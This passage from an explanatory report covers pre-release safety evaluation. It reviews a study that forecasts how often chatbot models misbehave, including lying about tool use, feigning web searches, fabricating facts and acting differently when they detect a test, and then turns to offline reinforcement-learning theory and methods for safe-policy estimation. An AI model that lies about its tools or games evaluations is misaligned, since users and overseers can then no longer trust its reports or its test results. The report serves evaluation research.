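| Data policy's own cost | 0.0077 |
| Old states with new actions | 0.0231 |
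| CPO's surrogate | 0.0351 |
| Target policy's true cost | 0.0405 |

Combining the data policy's states with the target policy's actions gives an estimate of three times the data policy's cost, because the target policy is three times as likely to take a bold step in the exposed state. But the target policy also spends 1.76 times as much of its time in that state, so its true cost is 5.3 times the data policy's.

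CPO's surrogate comes closer because its advantages account for the fact that a bold action in the normal state leads to the exposed state. Deployment simulation grades each reply on its own, without such a term, so it is not correct to first order. If boldness rises only from 0.1 to 0.11, evaluating new actions in old states captures 54 per cent of the increase in cost, while the surrogate captures 97 per cent.

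If a new model flatters users more than the earlier one did, its conversations may more often reach a point where the next reply encourages a delusion. The earlier model's conversations contain less flattering replies, so they would include too few such points.

### Predicted and observed rates

The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The researchers used about 200,000 conversations from each of the first three and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, software developers' traffic and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those uses.

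GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing facts or lying about the use of tools. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, which were based on contexts from GPT-5.2. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
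|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

One forecast correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The observed rate was 21 times the predicted rate.

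Across all three releases that the researchers made forecasts for, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

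Twelve of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low and seven were too high. The five that were wrong by more than a factor of two were all too low. A developer comparing these forecasts with a limit would therefore have been more likely to approve an unsafe model than to reject a safe one.

### Comparison with simpler forecasts

Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts, a conventional test that OpenAI already used. Challenging Prompts consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and it covers nine of the 11 content categories. Over the three releases, the observed rates of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

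Three of the conventional test's six misses were for extremism. The test found no extremism failures in any of the models, so it predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without those three cases, deployment simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the conventional test in seven. Deployment simulation still did better, but ten cases are too few to say by how much.

A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, was more accurate than deployment simulation for nine of the 20 categories. Based on the published rates, both methods had a median error of about a factor of 1.5, but the worst error was a factor of 21 for deployment simulation and a factor of five for the simpler forecast. On the researchers' main statistical measure, deployment simulation did not do better than the simpler forecast.

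They point out that the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those are the most important categories to predict, but nobody knows in advance which ones they will be. A forecast of no change is also, by definition, wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for all of them. The fairer conclusion is that the simulation can detect large changes but adds errors when little has changed.

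Another reason for caution is that the published comparison uses revised forecasts. The researchers publicly registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They later improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. In its summary, OpenAI describes the predictions as pre-registered but doesn't mention the revision.

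The original forecasts did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin. The revised forecasts did beat the conventional test, initially with a p-value of 0.006. The researchers then corrected a mistake that had made the test look worse than it was, which raised the p-value to 0.047. They say this result should not count as confirmatory.

### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on contexts from its own deployment. The model and contexts are the same as in deployment, so any difference between these replies and the real ones must come from the simulated environment or from chance. Comparing these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's contexts shows the effect of using old contexts. The total error is the product of these two factors, which can partly cancel.

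Using old contexts caused less error than imperfectly copying the product's environment. With a perfect copy, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the product's, a problem they have since fixed.

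This is good news for the use of old states, but it comes from one change of model, and several causes are mixed together in the factor of 2.5:

- People's requests change with the seasons, the news and new features of the product.
- Users may give a more capable model harder tasks.
- The contexts contain the earlier model's replies, which the new model might not have written.

The study measured only their combined effect. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns of a conversation brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. They also found that rates typically varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this variation. If not, using only the most recent contexts should reduce the error.

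Chance affects the forecasts most when the misbehaviour is rare. With about 200,000 contexts, the forecast for extremism depends on only two or three replies, and OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Chance doesn't explain the error for calculator hacking, though, because 200,000 replies would have contained about 70 cases at the observed rate, and the forecast corresponds to about three.

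The comparison cannot reveal the grader's mistakes, because the same grader judged both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half of all harmful replies, the forecast and the observed rate will both be half the true rate and will still agree. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated earlier, but their study did not measure this error. For some kinds of deception, the grader also relies on the chain of thought to identify the model's intentions.

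The audit in step 3 has the same weakness. In a retrospective test, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred more than about three times in 100,000 replies, assuming that the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.

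### Whether the model can tell

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which would add another error to the forecast. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or a test. It classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones, and at least 98.9 per cent of the records from each group of conventional tests. In their chains of thought, models mentioned being tested for alignment in only 0.018 per cent of real conversations and 0.007 per cent of simulated ones.

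However, the simulated conversations in this experiment used GPT-5.2's own contexts, so the result doesn't show whether a new model would notice that another model had written the earlier replies.

A model that recognises a test may still look less safe on it than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how well six models respected warnings in a conventional test and in similar real coding work. All six did worse on the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, possibly because they often misjudged its purpose. The models succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they guessed the purpose correctly and 23 per cent when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The tests and real cases were only roughly matched, but the gap supports using real contexts.

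### Agents that use tools

Replacing one reply is harder when the model is an agent that edits files, runs commands and sends network requests. A single turn can contain hundreds of these actions, and each result affects what the agent does next.

To avoid running an unreleased model on live systems, Williams and colleagues had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. The original agent was GPT-5.4, the candidate was GPT-5.5, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. To make its responses realistic, they gave the simulator:

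- the original record, so that it could return the same result when the candidate made the same request;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a searchable database of past requests and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

In the main check, GPT-5.4 was given a real continuation and a simulated one and asked to identify the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulation was made without the extra information, and 49.5 per cent of the time when it was made with all of it, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But GPT-5.4 was also the simulator, so a different judge might detect flaws that it missed.

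The researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own contexts and got rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. This tests the simulated tools, but not the effect of switching to a new model. They also forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5, which was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories in simulation. However, neither the paper nor OpenAI's summary compares these forecasts with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, so there is no published evidence yet that the method predicts a new agent's behaviour.

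Errors may also be larger with agents. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original record helps less when the candidate takes a very different path. The simulator then has to invent more of what happens, and one wrong response can lead the agent to states it would never have reached in reality. According to Infobae, OpenAI has also warned that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that a scenario is artificial, even when the conversation is real.

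### Public conversations and outside checks

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. It is also useful for testing how much old contexts matter, because its users, tasks and model replies all differ from those of a recent deployment.

For each of three models, Williams and colleagues regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT contexts. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 64 per cent of the time, a little better than chance.

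*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The forecasts correlated with the observed rates at 0.65, and 95 per cent of them were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at close to the real rate, although the models that wrote the original replies did not show this behaviour.

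Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors for the six categories most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times those for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they give for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The larger figure may come from raw rates, where a forecast close to zero produces a very large ratio. Either way, short chats from 2023 are a poor substitute for the contexts in which agents work.

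Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 3.6 to 4.0, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two methods gave almost the same ranking. Petri uses invented scenarios that target serious misbehaviour, so the agreement could mean that ordinary chats reveal serious risks, but Sheahan and Carroll are unsure because it could also mean that both methods mostly measure common faults. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but a judge from another company would have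 been a better check.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) still lists deployment simulation among the company's methods. But almost all the evidence for it comes from OpenAI, which supplied the models, the conversations and the graders. No one appears to have replicated the work independently, and detailed criticism is scarce. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reader asked what makes models suspect a test during the simulation. The reply mentioned tool errors and other unexpected events, which also occur in real use.

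Anyone can now run the simulation on WildChat, but only the developer can measure the rates in real use that are needed to check its forecasts. To their credit, the researchers registered their forecasts publicly, reported that the method did no better than assuming no change, and corrected two mistakes that had made their results look better than they were.

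## What can be known about states the data barely cover?

Suppose the data policy in the three-state example never takes a bold step. Every trajectory then stays in the normal state, and every recorded cost is 0. Two versions of the environment could differ only in the cost of a step in the harmed state, which is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The data policy would produce the same data in both, but the target policy's normalised cost would be 0.365 in the first and 0 in the second.

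No estimator can be accurate in both versions. The data are identical, so the estimate is too, and in at least one version it is off by at least half of 0.365, or about 0.18. Collecting more trajectories does not help, because they would all be the same. Confidence bounds have the same problem. An upper bound that is correct 95 per cent of the time when harm has a cost must be at least 0.365 in 95 per cent of datasets. The datasets look the same when harm has no cost, so the bound is just as high in that version. With any limit below 0.365, a valid test will therefore almost always reject the target policy, even if the policy is harmless.

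The data still bound the target policy's cost if costs lie between 0 and 1. The policy follows the recorded path until its first bold step, which accounts for 27 per cent of its discounted time. Anything could happen in the other 73 per cent, so its normalised cost is between 0 and 0.73. For a policy with a boldness of 0.01, the range is only 0 to 0.083.

Thin data can be almost as uninformative as missing data. If the data policy's boldness is 0.001, two bold steps in a row happen about once in a million steps. About 99 per cent of datasets with 10,000 steps would contain no harm, so they can't show whether harm is costly.

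### Coverage as a number

The usual measure of coverage is the largest visitation ratio,

ω_max = max over s and a of d^π′(s, a) / d^D(s, a).

It is infinite if the target policy reaches a state and action that the data never include. If it is finite, it limits the cost directly. Costs are never negative, so

normalised J_C(π′) = E_D[ω(s, a) C(s, a)] ≤ ω_max × E_D[C(s, a)].

With the original data policy, whose boldness is 0.1, ω_max is 15.8. This largest ratio occurs for bold steps in the harmed state, which the target policy visits 5.27 times as often as the data policy does and where it is three times as likely to be bold. Suppose another problem has the same ω_max, harm has a cost of 1, and 10,000 independent samples contain no harm. With 95 per cent confidence, the average cost under the data policy is then below about 0.0003, so the target policy's average cost is below about 0.0047.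 A dataset without harm can therefore show that a new policy is safe, but only if ω_max is already known.

Coverage also determines how much a cost critic's mistakes matter. The critic's error in the expected cost is 1/(1−γ) times its average residual ρ under the target policy. Rewriting that as an average over the data and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|error| ≤ 1/(1−γ) × E_D[ω |ρ|] ≤ 1/(1−γ) × √E_D[ω²] × √E_D[ρ²].

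The mean of ω² over the data equals the mean of ω over the target policy's visitation, so it is at most ω_max. If the critic's typical residual in the data is 0.01, the error in the example's normalised cost is at most √15.8 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04. Sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, so if ω_max is ten times larger, keeping the same guarantee takes about ten times as much data.

An algorithm that searches for a policy needs broader coverage because it may have to evaluate any policy during the search. The standard condition, concentrability, requires a finite limit on the same kind of ratio for every policy at every time step. Le and colleagues' M, about 144 in the example, is such a limit.

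Neither number can be calculated from the data alone. A dataset shows which actions are missing from the recorded states, but not where those actions lead or how long the target policy would stay there.

### Why a good function class is not enough

No dataset can cover every state of a robot with cameras and a dozen joints, so researchers hope that a learned function will generalise from recorded states to similar ones, as it does in ordinary prediction. If the quantity being predicted is a weighted sum of known features, and the training data vary in all of those features, least-squares regression gives accurate predictions even for inputs unlike the training data.

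Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, show that this does not carry over to policy evaluation. They make two generous assumptions:

- The true value function of every policy is a weighted sum of d known features, with separate weights for each of the H steps in a run.
- The data are spread as evenly as possible over the features. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E_D[φφᵀ], where φ is the vector of features, is 1/d. This is the highest value it can have when feature vectors have a length of at most 1.

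For a run of one step, regression works well under these assumptions. For H steps and d features, Wang and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9. With 20 features and 10 steps, that is about ten billion samples. The hard cases have only two actions and a number of states proportional to d × H, so the bound does not come from a large number of states or actions.

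Errors can grow at every step. Suppose each recorded state has one of k features, with a value of 1, but the target policy visits a mixed state that has all k features, each with a value of 1/√k. Both kinds of feature vector have length 1. The prediction for the mixed state is the sum of the k weights divided by √k, so if every weight is too high by e, the prediction is too high by √k × e. If recorded actions lead to such a mixed state, this larger error enters their labels and can be multiplied by √k again one step earlier. With k = 10, ten steps multiply the error by 100,000. Keeping the final error below 1 requires an initial error below 0.00001, which takes about ten billion samples.

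The data in this illustration vary in every feature but never include the mixed state, so ω_max is infinite. Dylan Foster (not Dean Foster, Wang's co-author), Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that concentrability would not solve the problem, as Chen and Jiang had conjectured in 2019.

In Foster and colleagues' main construction, the concentrability limit is at most 16, there are two actions, and the algorithm has only two candidate functions. The true value function of every policy is one of these two. Yet with fewer than about S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, any algorithm will return a policy whose reward is far below the best in some environment. For a billion states, this minimum is only about a thousand samples, up to a constant factor. But S has no upper limit, so no fixed amount of data is enough for every problem of this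 kind. The theorem is about learning a policy, but they note that the construction extends to evaluating one.

The cause is extra data from states that no policy can reach, which creates false correlations that leave the transition rules uncertain. Data recorded by running real policies cannot contain such states, so Foster and colleagues prove another bound for that case. Up to constants, the number of samples needed is at least the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), where C is the concentrability limit. This bound is much weaker, and at γ = 0.9 it never exceeds about 1,000 samples. It reaches a million only if C is at least about 640, γ is at least about 0.95 and the number of states is enormous.

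There are several ways out:

- The data policy can be close to the target policy. Wang and colleagues show that this makes evaluation feasible even when the only assumption about the functions is that they can represent the true values.
- The function class can satisfy Bellman completeness, which together with concentrability makes fitted Q methods efficient.
- The researcher may be able to restart the environment from recorded states and try new actions, which a simulator allows but a fixed dataset does not.

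Both papers describe worst cases, and policies for ordinary robots may be far easier to evaluate. But a developer who wants a guarantee has to assume that their problem is one of the easier ones.

### Which estimators did best in comparisons

Experiments can show how estimators behave on more ordinary problems. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* was an early attempt to compare a broad range of estimators fairly. Earlier papers had tested their methods under such different conditions that practitioners could not tell which to choose. The four researchers released their software as a common benchmark. Three of them had introduced FQE, and the fourth, Nan Jiang, had co-authored the doubly robust method for trajectories.

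In 2021, Fu and colleagues released DOPE, a benchmark for deep off-policy evaluation. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), one half uses data recorded while an agent was learning, and the policies to be evaluated come from algorithms trained on those data. The other half mixes data from random exploration, human demonstrations, hand-built controllers and trained agents. *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that these sources cover the states and actions to different degrees, which makes the benchmark useful for studying thin coverage.

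DOPE scores an estimator by its average absolute error, by whether it ranks policies in the right order, and by its regret, which is the reward lost by picking the policy it rates highest. The last two are poor guides for a safety check, because an estimator that halved every cost would score perfectly on both and still let unsafe policies pass. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) uses similar scores to compare FQE, doubly robust estimation, importance sampling, visitation ratios and two model-based methods on runs of up to 768 steps.

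*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (Biswas, Li and Zhu, September 2026) proposes a method called Mixed-AC. Like FQE, it learns a value function from the Bellman equation, but it mixes the equation's error over one step with its error over two. Looking two steps ahead can reduce the bias of a value function that is too simple, but it requires multiplying two action weights, which adds variance. The method looks for a value function whose errors average to zero when multiplied by a set of test functions, which it builds from predictions of the next two states, rather than squaring the errors.

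The method was tested on two artificial problems, one of which hides part of the state, and on four simulated tasks for a robot arm. The table shows the mean squared error in the policy's estimated value, averaged over 100 repetitions with γ = 0.9. The other three methods estimate visitation ratios.

| Environment | Mixed-AC | BestDICE | GenDICE | DualDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, fully observed | 0.047 | 0.004 | 1.783 | 0.120 |
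| Artificial, partly hidden | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.126 |
| Opening a door | 0.115 | 0.436 | 0.125 | 0.641 |
| Opening a drawer | 0.077 | 0.110 | 0.081 | 0.165 |
| Pressing a button | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Opening a faucet | 0.159 | 0.693 | 0.324 | 0.826 |

Mixed-AC had the lowest error in five of the six environments, although its lead over GenDICE on the door and drawer tasks could have been due to chance. Biswas and colleagues compared it with FQE on a different measure, the average squared error of the predicted values of individual states. FQE's error was between 1.5 and 14 times as large as Mixed-AC's on the robot tasks, but about an eighth as large on the fully observed artificial problem. A developer would need to know which kind of problem they had before choosing an estimator.

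Mixing steps contributed little, even when the researchers used the true values to pick the best mixture. That mixture improved on the one-step version by 2 per cent on the door task, by 17 per cent on the faucet task, and not at all on the drawer task. They found that no rule based only on the recorded data reliably picked the best mixture.

These results don't show how the methods would handle missing data. The theory assumes that the data policy can take every action the target policy might take. On the robot tasks, the data policy was a mixture of the target policy and a more exploratory one, so the data included the target policy's own behaviour.

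These benchmarks score estimates of reward. Le and colleagues' comparison on braking and lane-keeping is an exception, but the car braked often, so the data contained many examples of the relevant cost. An estimator that does well on a reward given at every step could still fail on a cost that appears in one run out of a thousand.

### Assuming the worst

One response to missing data is pessimism, which means using a high cost estimate wherever data are scarce. Its simplest form assumes that every unrecorded step leads to permanent harm. In the example where the data policy is never bold, this gives the target policy a cost of 0.73, the top of the possible range. With a cost limit of 0.33, pessimism would allow a boldness of up to 0.055, where the true cost is only 0.023. The true cost stays within the limit up to a boldness of 0.275, so pessimism ensures that the limit is met but rules out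 most of the boldness that would meet it.

This form of pessimism needs a list of what the data include. With continuous states, hardly any state occurs twice, so the developer must decide how similar two states must be for one to count as evidence about the other. Many algorithms instead raise a learned cost critic's estimates or, like COptiDICE, reweight the recorded costs upwards. Reweighting has no effect if the recorded costs are all zero.

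Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, tested that situation by removing all the unsafe data from datasets for 17 simulated robot tasks. CCAC, a method designed to estimate costs conservatively, met the safety limit on only three tasks. Its average cost was 12.6 times the limit, the highest of the six existing methods they tried, although nearly half of that average came from a single task. Imitating the recorded actions did not meet the limit on any task, but its average cost was lower, at 4.4 times the limit.

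### Generating the missing violations

Xue and colleagues' own method, PROCO, brings in knowledge from outside the data. Someone describes the safety constraint in ordinary language, and a large language model turns the description into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The method then works as follows:

1. Check the program against up to 100 recorded violations, all of which it must label as unsafe. It must also label a chosen share of the safe data as unsafe, so that it is cautious but not absurdly so. If it fails, the language model tries again with feedback.
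2. Train several models of the environment on the recorded transitions.
3. Start from recorded states and simulate a few steps of the current policy in these models, with some random noise in the actions. Keep only the simulated runs that end up in a violation.
4. Use those runs to train a function that predicts the worst violation ahead, taking the most dangerous of the models' predictions for each next state.
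5. Pass this function to an existing safe-learning algorithm in place of its usual cost critic.

The simulation is meant to find states that are safe now but from which harm is unavoidable, such as when a robot is moving too fast to stop before a wall. It helps if the program also labels states close to the wall as unsafe, because the simulation then needs fewer steps to reach a violation and the models' errors have less time to build up.

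The table shows averages over the 17 tasks for three algorithms, before and after adding PROCO. A cost of 1 or less counts as safe.

| Algorithm | Cost | Tasks within the limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

FISOR, the method that met the safety limit on all 26 tasks in Kim and colleagues' tests, met it on none of these 17 tasks when its data contained no violations. PROCO restored most of the safety, but the algorithms lost between half and three-quarters of their reward.

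The experiment is an easier test of the method than a real shortage of violations would be. The datasets came from policies that did break the constraint, and Xue and colleagues removed the violations afterwards. The remaining data probably included many states just short of a violation, from which a model can learn how the robot approaches danger. A cautious operator's data would contain few such states. The language model can indicate that the harmed state is bad, but if no recorded step is bold, neither it nor the environment models can learn from the data that two bold steps lead there.

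Xue and colleagues' theory fills this gap with an assumption about the learned models. One version assumes that the true environment is among the models' predictions, and a weaker version assumes that the models' errors are small for the policy in question. In the harder navigation tasks, longer simulations made the policies less safe, which suggests that those errors matter in practice.

PROCO is also a method for learning a policy, not for measuring its expected cost. The researchers compared its classifications of states with those of a version of FISOR trained on many real violations, and PROCO almost never classified a state as safe when that version classified it as unsafe. This is useful evidence about which states are unsafe, but not about how often a policy would reach them.

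### Collecting new data within a safety limit

The direct solution to missing evidence is to collect it. Chen and colleagues, and Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024) in *SaVeR*, ask which policy should collect the data if that policy must itself stay safe.

Chen and colleagues start with a single decision. If a collection policy μ chooses the actions and importance weights correct for the difference, the variance of the estimated reward is

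Σ_a π′(a | s)² R(s, a)² / μ(a | s) − (expected reward)².

Without a safety limit, the best μ takes each action with probability proportional to π′(a | s) × |R(s, a)|, so it favors the actions that contribute most to the estimate. Chen and colleagues also require μ's expected cost to be at most 1 + ε times the target policy's. The target policy always meets this requirement, so the best permitted μ gives an estimate whose variance is no higher than that from running the target policy.

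For longer runs, the SCOPE algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, it replaces the squared reward with a quantity that also includes the uncertainty from later steps, then solves the same one-step problem. The cost requirement applies in every state, which is stricter than limiting the average cost over whole runs.

With ε = 0, SCOPE's runs in a simulated grid world had a safety cost about 15 per cent lower than the target policy's. A competing method that ignored safety was slightly more accurate for the same number of runs, but its safety cost was about 60 per cent higher than the target policy's. On five simulated robots, SCOPE was as accurate as running the target policy, and its total safety cost was 25 to 58 per cent lower.

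These savings apply to estimates of reward, where cost only limits data collection. Estimating the cost itself is less promising. For example, consider a single decision where a bold step costs 1, a careful step costs nothing, and the target policy takes the bold step with probability 0.3. The most informative policy would always take the bold step. With ε = 0, the best permitted policy takes it with probability 0.3, which is no improvement on the target policy. Doubling the permitted expected cost per trial raises that probability to 0.6 and cuts the variance from 0.21 to 0.06.

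SCOPE has two further limitations as a safety check. Its safety limit is set relative to the target policy, so if that policy is dangerous, the data collection may be just as dangerous. It must also estimate the costs of candidate collection policies from existing data, using a method such as FQE, and those estimates are least reliable where coverage is thin. Chen and colleagues recommend running the target policy if the existing dataset is too small, but a safety check is supposed to happen before that policy is run.

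SaVeR measures safety against a trusted baseline policy instead. It gives each action a safety value, where higher is safer, and requires the total over all runs so far to stay above a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have achieved. Before each run, it calculates a cautious estimate of how far the total is above this minimum, which serves as a safety budget:

- If the budget is negative, it runs the baseline.
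- If the budget is not negative and it is still among the first √K of K runs, it explores to learn how safe the different actions are.
- Otherwise, it runs the policy that should reduce the error fastest. This policy favours actions that the target policy takes often and whose outcomes vary a lot.

Suppose each step has a safety value of 0 in the harmed state and 1 elsewhere. A baseline that is never bold then averages 1, and the target policy averages 0.635. With α = 0.1, at most 27 per cent of the runs could use the target policy.

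Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the gap between SaVeR's error and that of an ideal safe method, which knows in advance how much each action's outcomes vary, shrinks at a rate of about n^(−3/2) for n samples. In general, no algorithm can make this gap shrink faster. In four small experiments, including one on a grid of 16 cells and one using film ratings, SaVeR stayed within the safety limit and had a lower error than a method that alternated between the target policy and the baseline.

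Some problems are intractable. In one example, the baseline action has a safety value of 0.5, another action is slightly safer, and both have almost constant rewards. A third action has a safety value of 0 and a highly variable reward. If the target policy takes all three equally often, the most accurate estimate would come from devoting 89 per cent of the samples to the unsafe action, but with α = 0.1, the safety limit allows at most 25 per cent.

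SaVeR's main assumption is that the transition probabilities are known, although they are usually the largest unknown in this problem. Its safety limit also applies to the running total across runs, so a long series of safe runs can offset a very harmful one. That may be acceptable for film recommendations. In the three-state example, a single visit to the harmed state would show whether harm is costly, but the agent could never leave that state.

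## Do the estimates survive optimisation and rare harms?

Most of the guarantees so far apply to a policy chosen before anyone looks at its estimated cost. An optimiser estimates the costs of many policies and keeps one with a low estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the policy it keeps is usually too low.

Suppose an algorithm compares 100 policies, each with a true cost of 0.12, and the limit is 0.10. The estimates are independent and unbiased, with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 0.01. A policy passes if its estimate is at least two standard errors below its true cost, which happens about 2.3 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the 100 passes is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. Adding a safe policy that earns less reward would not help, because an algorithm that chooses the passing policy with the highest reward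 would still return an unsafe one about 90 per cent of the time.

Four times as much data would halve the standard error and reduce that chance to 0.3 per cent. But if the algorithm then compared a million such policies, at least one would almost certainly pass.

In practice, similar policies evaluated on the same data have similar errors, so a thousand nearly identical policies provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a mistake. But precision also varies between policies. A policy with a true cost of 0.12 passes 25 per cent of the time when the standard error is 0.03, about 11 times as often as when it is 0.01. Policies far from the data policy tend to have the largest standard errors, so the search favours the policies for which the data provide the least evidence.

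### Cost critics under optimisation

The same thing happens to cost critics, as Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) show in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They study off-policy training, in which an algorithm stores transitions from many earlier versions of the policy and learns from them repeatedly. This takes far fewer runs than CPO. But while fitted Q evaluation trains a critic for a fixed policy, here the policy and the critic change together. The standard method, which *SGPC* also describes, trains the policy to minimise

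−Q̂_R(s, a) + λ Q̂_C(s, a),

where s is a stored state, a is the policy's action there, and Q̂_R and Q̂_C are the critics for reward and cost. Whenever λ is above zero, this favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates, as fitted Q iteration does.

For example, suppose two actions both have a true cost of 1, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 0.5 three times out of four and 1.5 otherwise, so it averages 0.75, which is 0.25 too low. The critic then uses this low value in the labels for earlier states. If every step adds another shortfall of 0.25, the total at γ = 0.9 is 0.25 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.5.

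The Lagrange multiplier λ can make matters worse. If the estimated cost is under the limit but the true cost is over it, the algorithm lowers λ when it should raise it.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect in SAC-Lag, a common off-policy method with a Lagrange multiplier. On two simulated tasks, they compared the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost of 100 new episodes. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policies often broke the limit.

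#### Adding a margin

Their own method, CAL, trains several cost critics from different starting weights and uses

cost estimate = mean prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions.

If five critics predict 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is 1.4, and k = 0.5 gives an estimate of 10 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 10.7. CAL also replaces λ with max(0, λ + c × (estimate − κ)), where κ is the cost limit and c is a chosen constant. The penalty rises as soon as the estimate exceeds the limit, before λ itself grows. Wu and colleagues argue that this keeps the policy in one region, where data accumulate, the critics agree more closely and the margin shrinks.

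In benchmark tests, CAL matched the reward and safety of the best on-policy methods with far fewer samples and violations. Setting k to zero made violations much more frequent, and on two Safety Gym tasks the method never settled within the limit. A very large k reduced the reward.

They also tested CAL on a real advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where the bidding policy could change only once a week. The constraint was that each advertiser should get a target return on its spending. In the fourth week, CAL's violation rate was modestly lower than those of four other methods, at 17.3 per cent compared with between 19.5 and 23.1 per cent. It also brought in more than twice as much money as the best of them.

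CAL's margin depends on disagreement between critics that learn from the same data, so it is small when they all make the same mistake. On one task where costs were rare, CAL's estimates were not cautious early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning from so few costs. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) instead requires the critic's average prediction for unsafe actions, and for actions outside the data, to be at least a chosen value. This creates a margin even where all the critics would predict zero, but the developer has to choose the value and the actions it applies to.

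#### COX-Q

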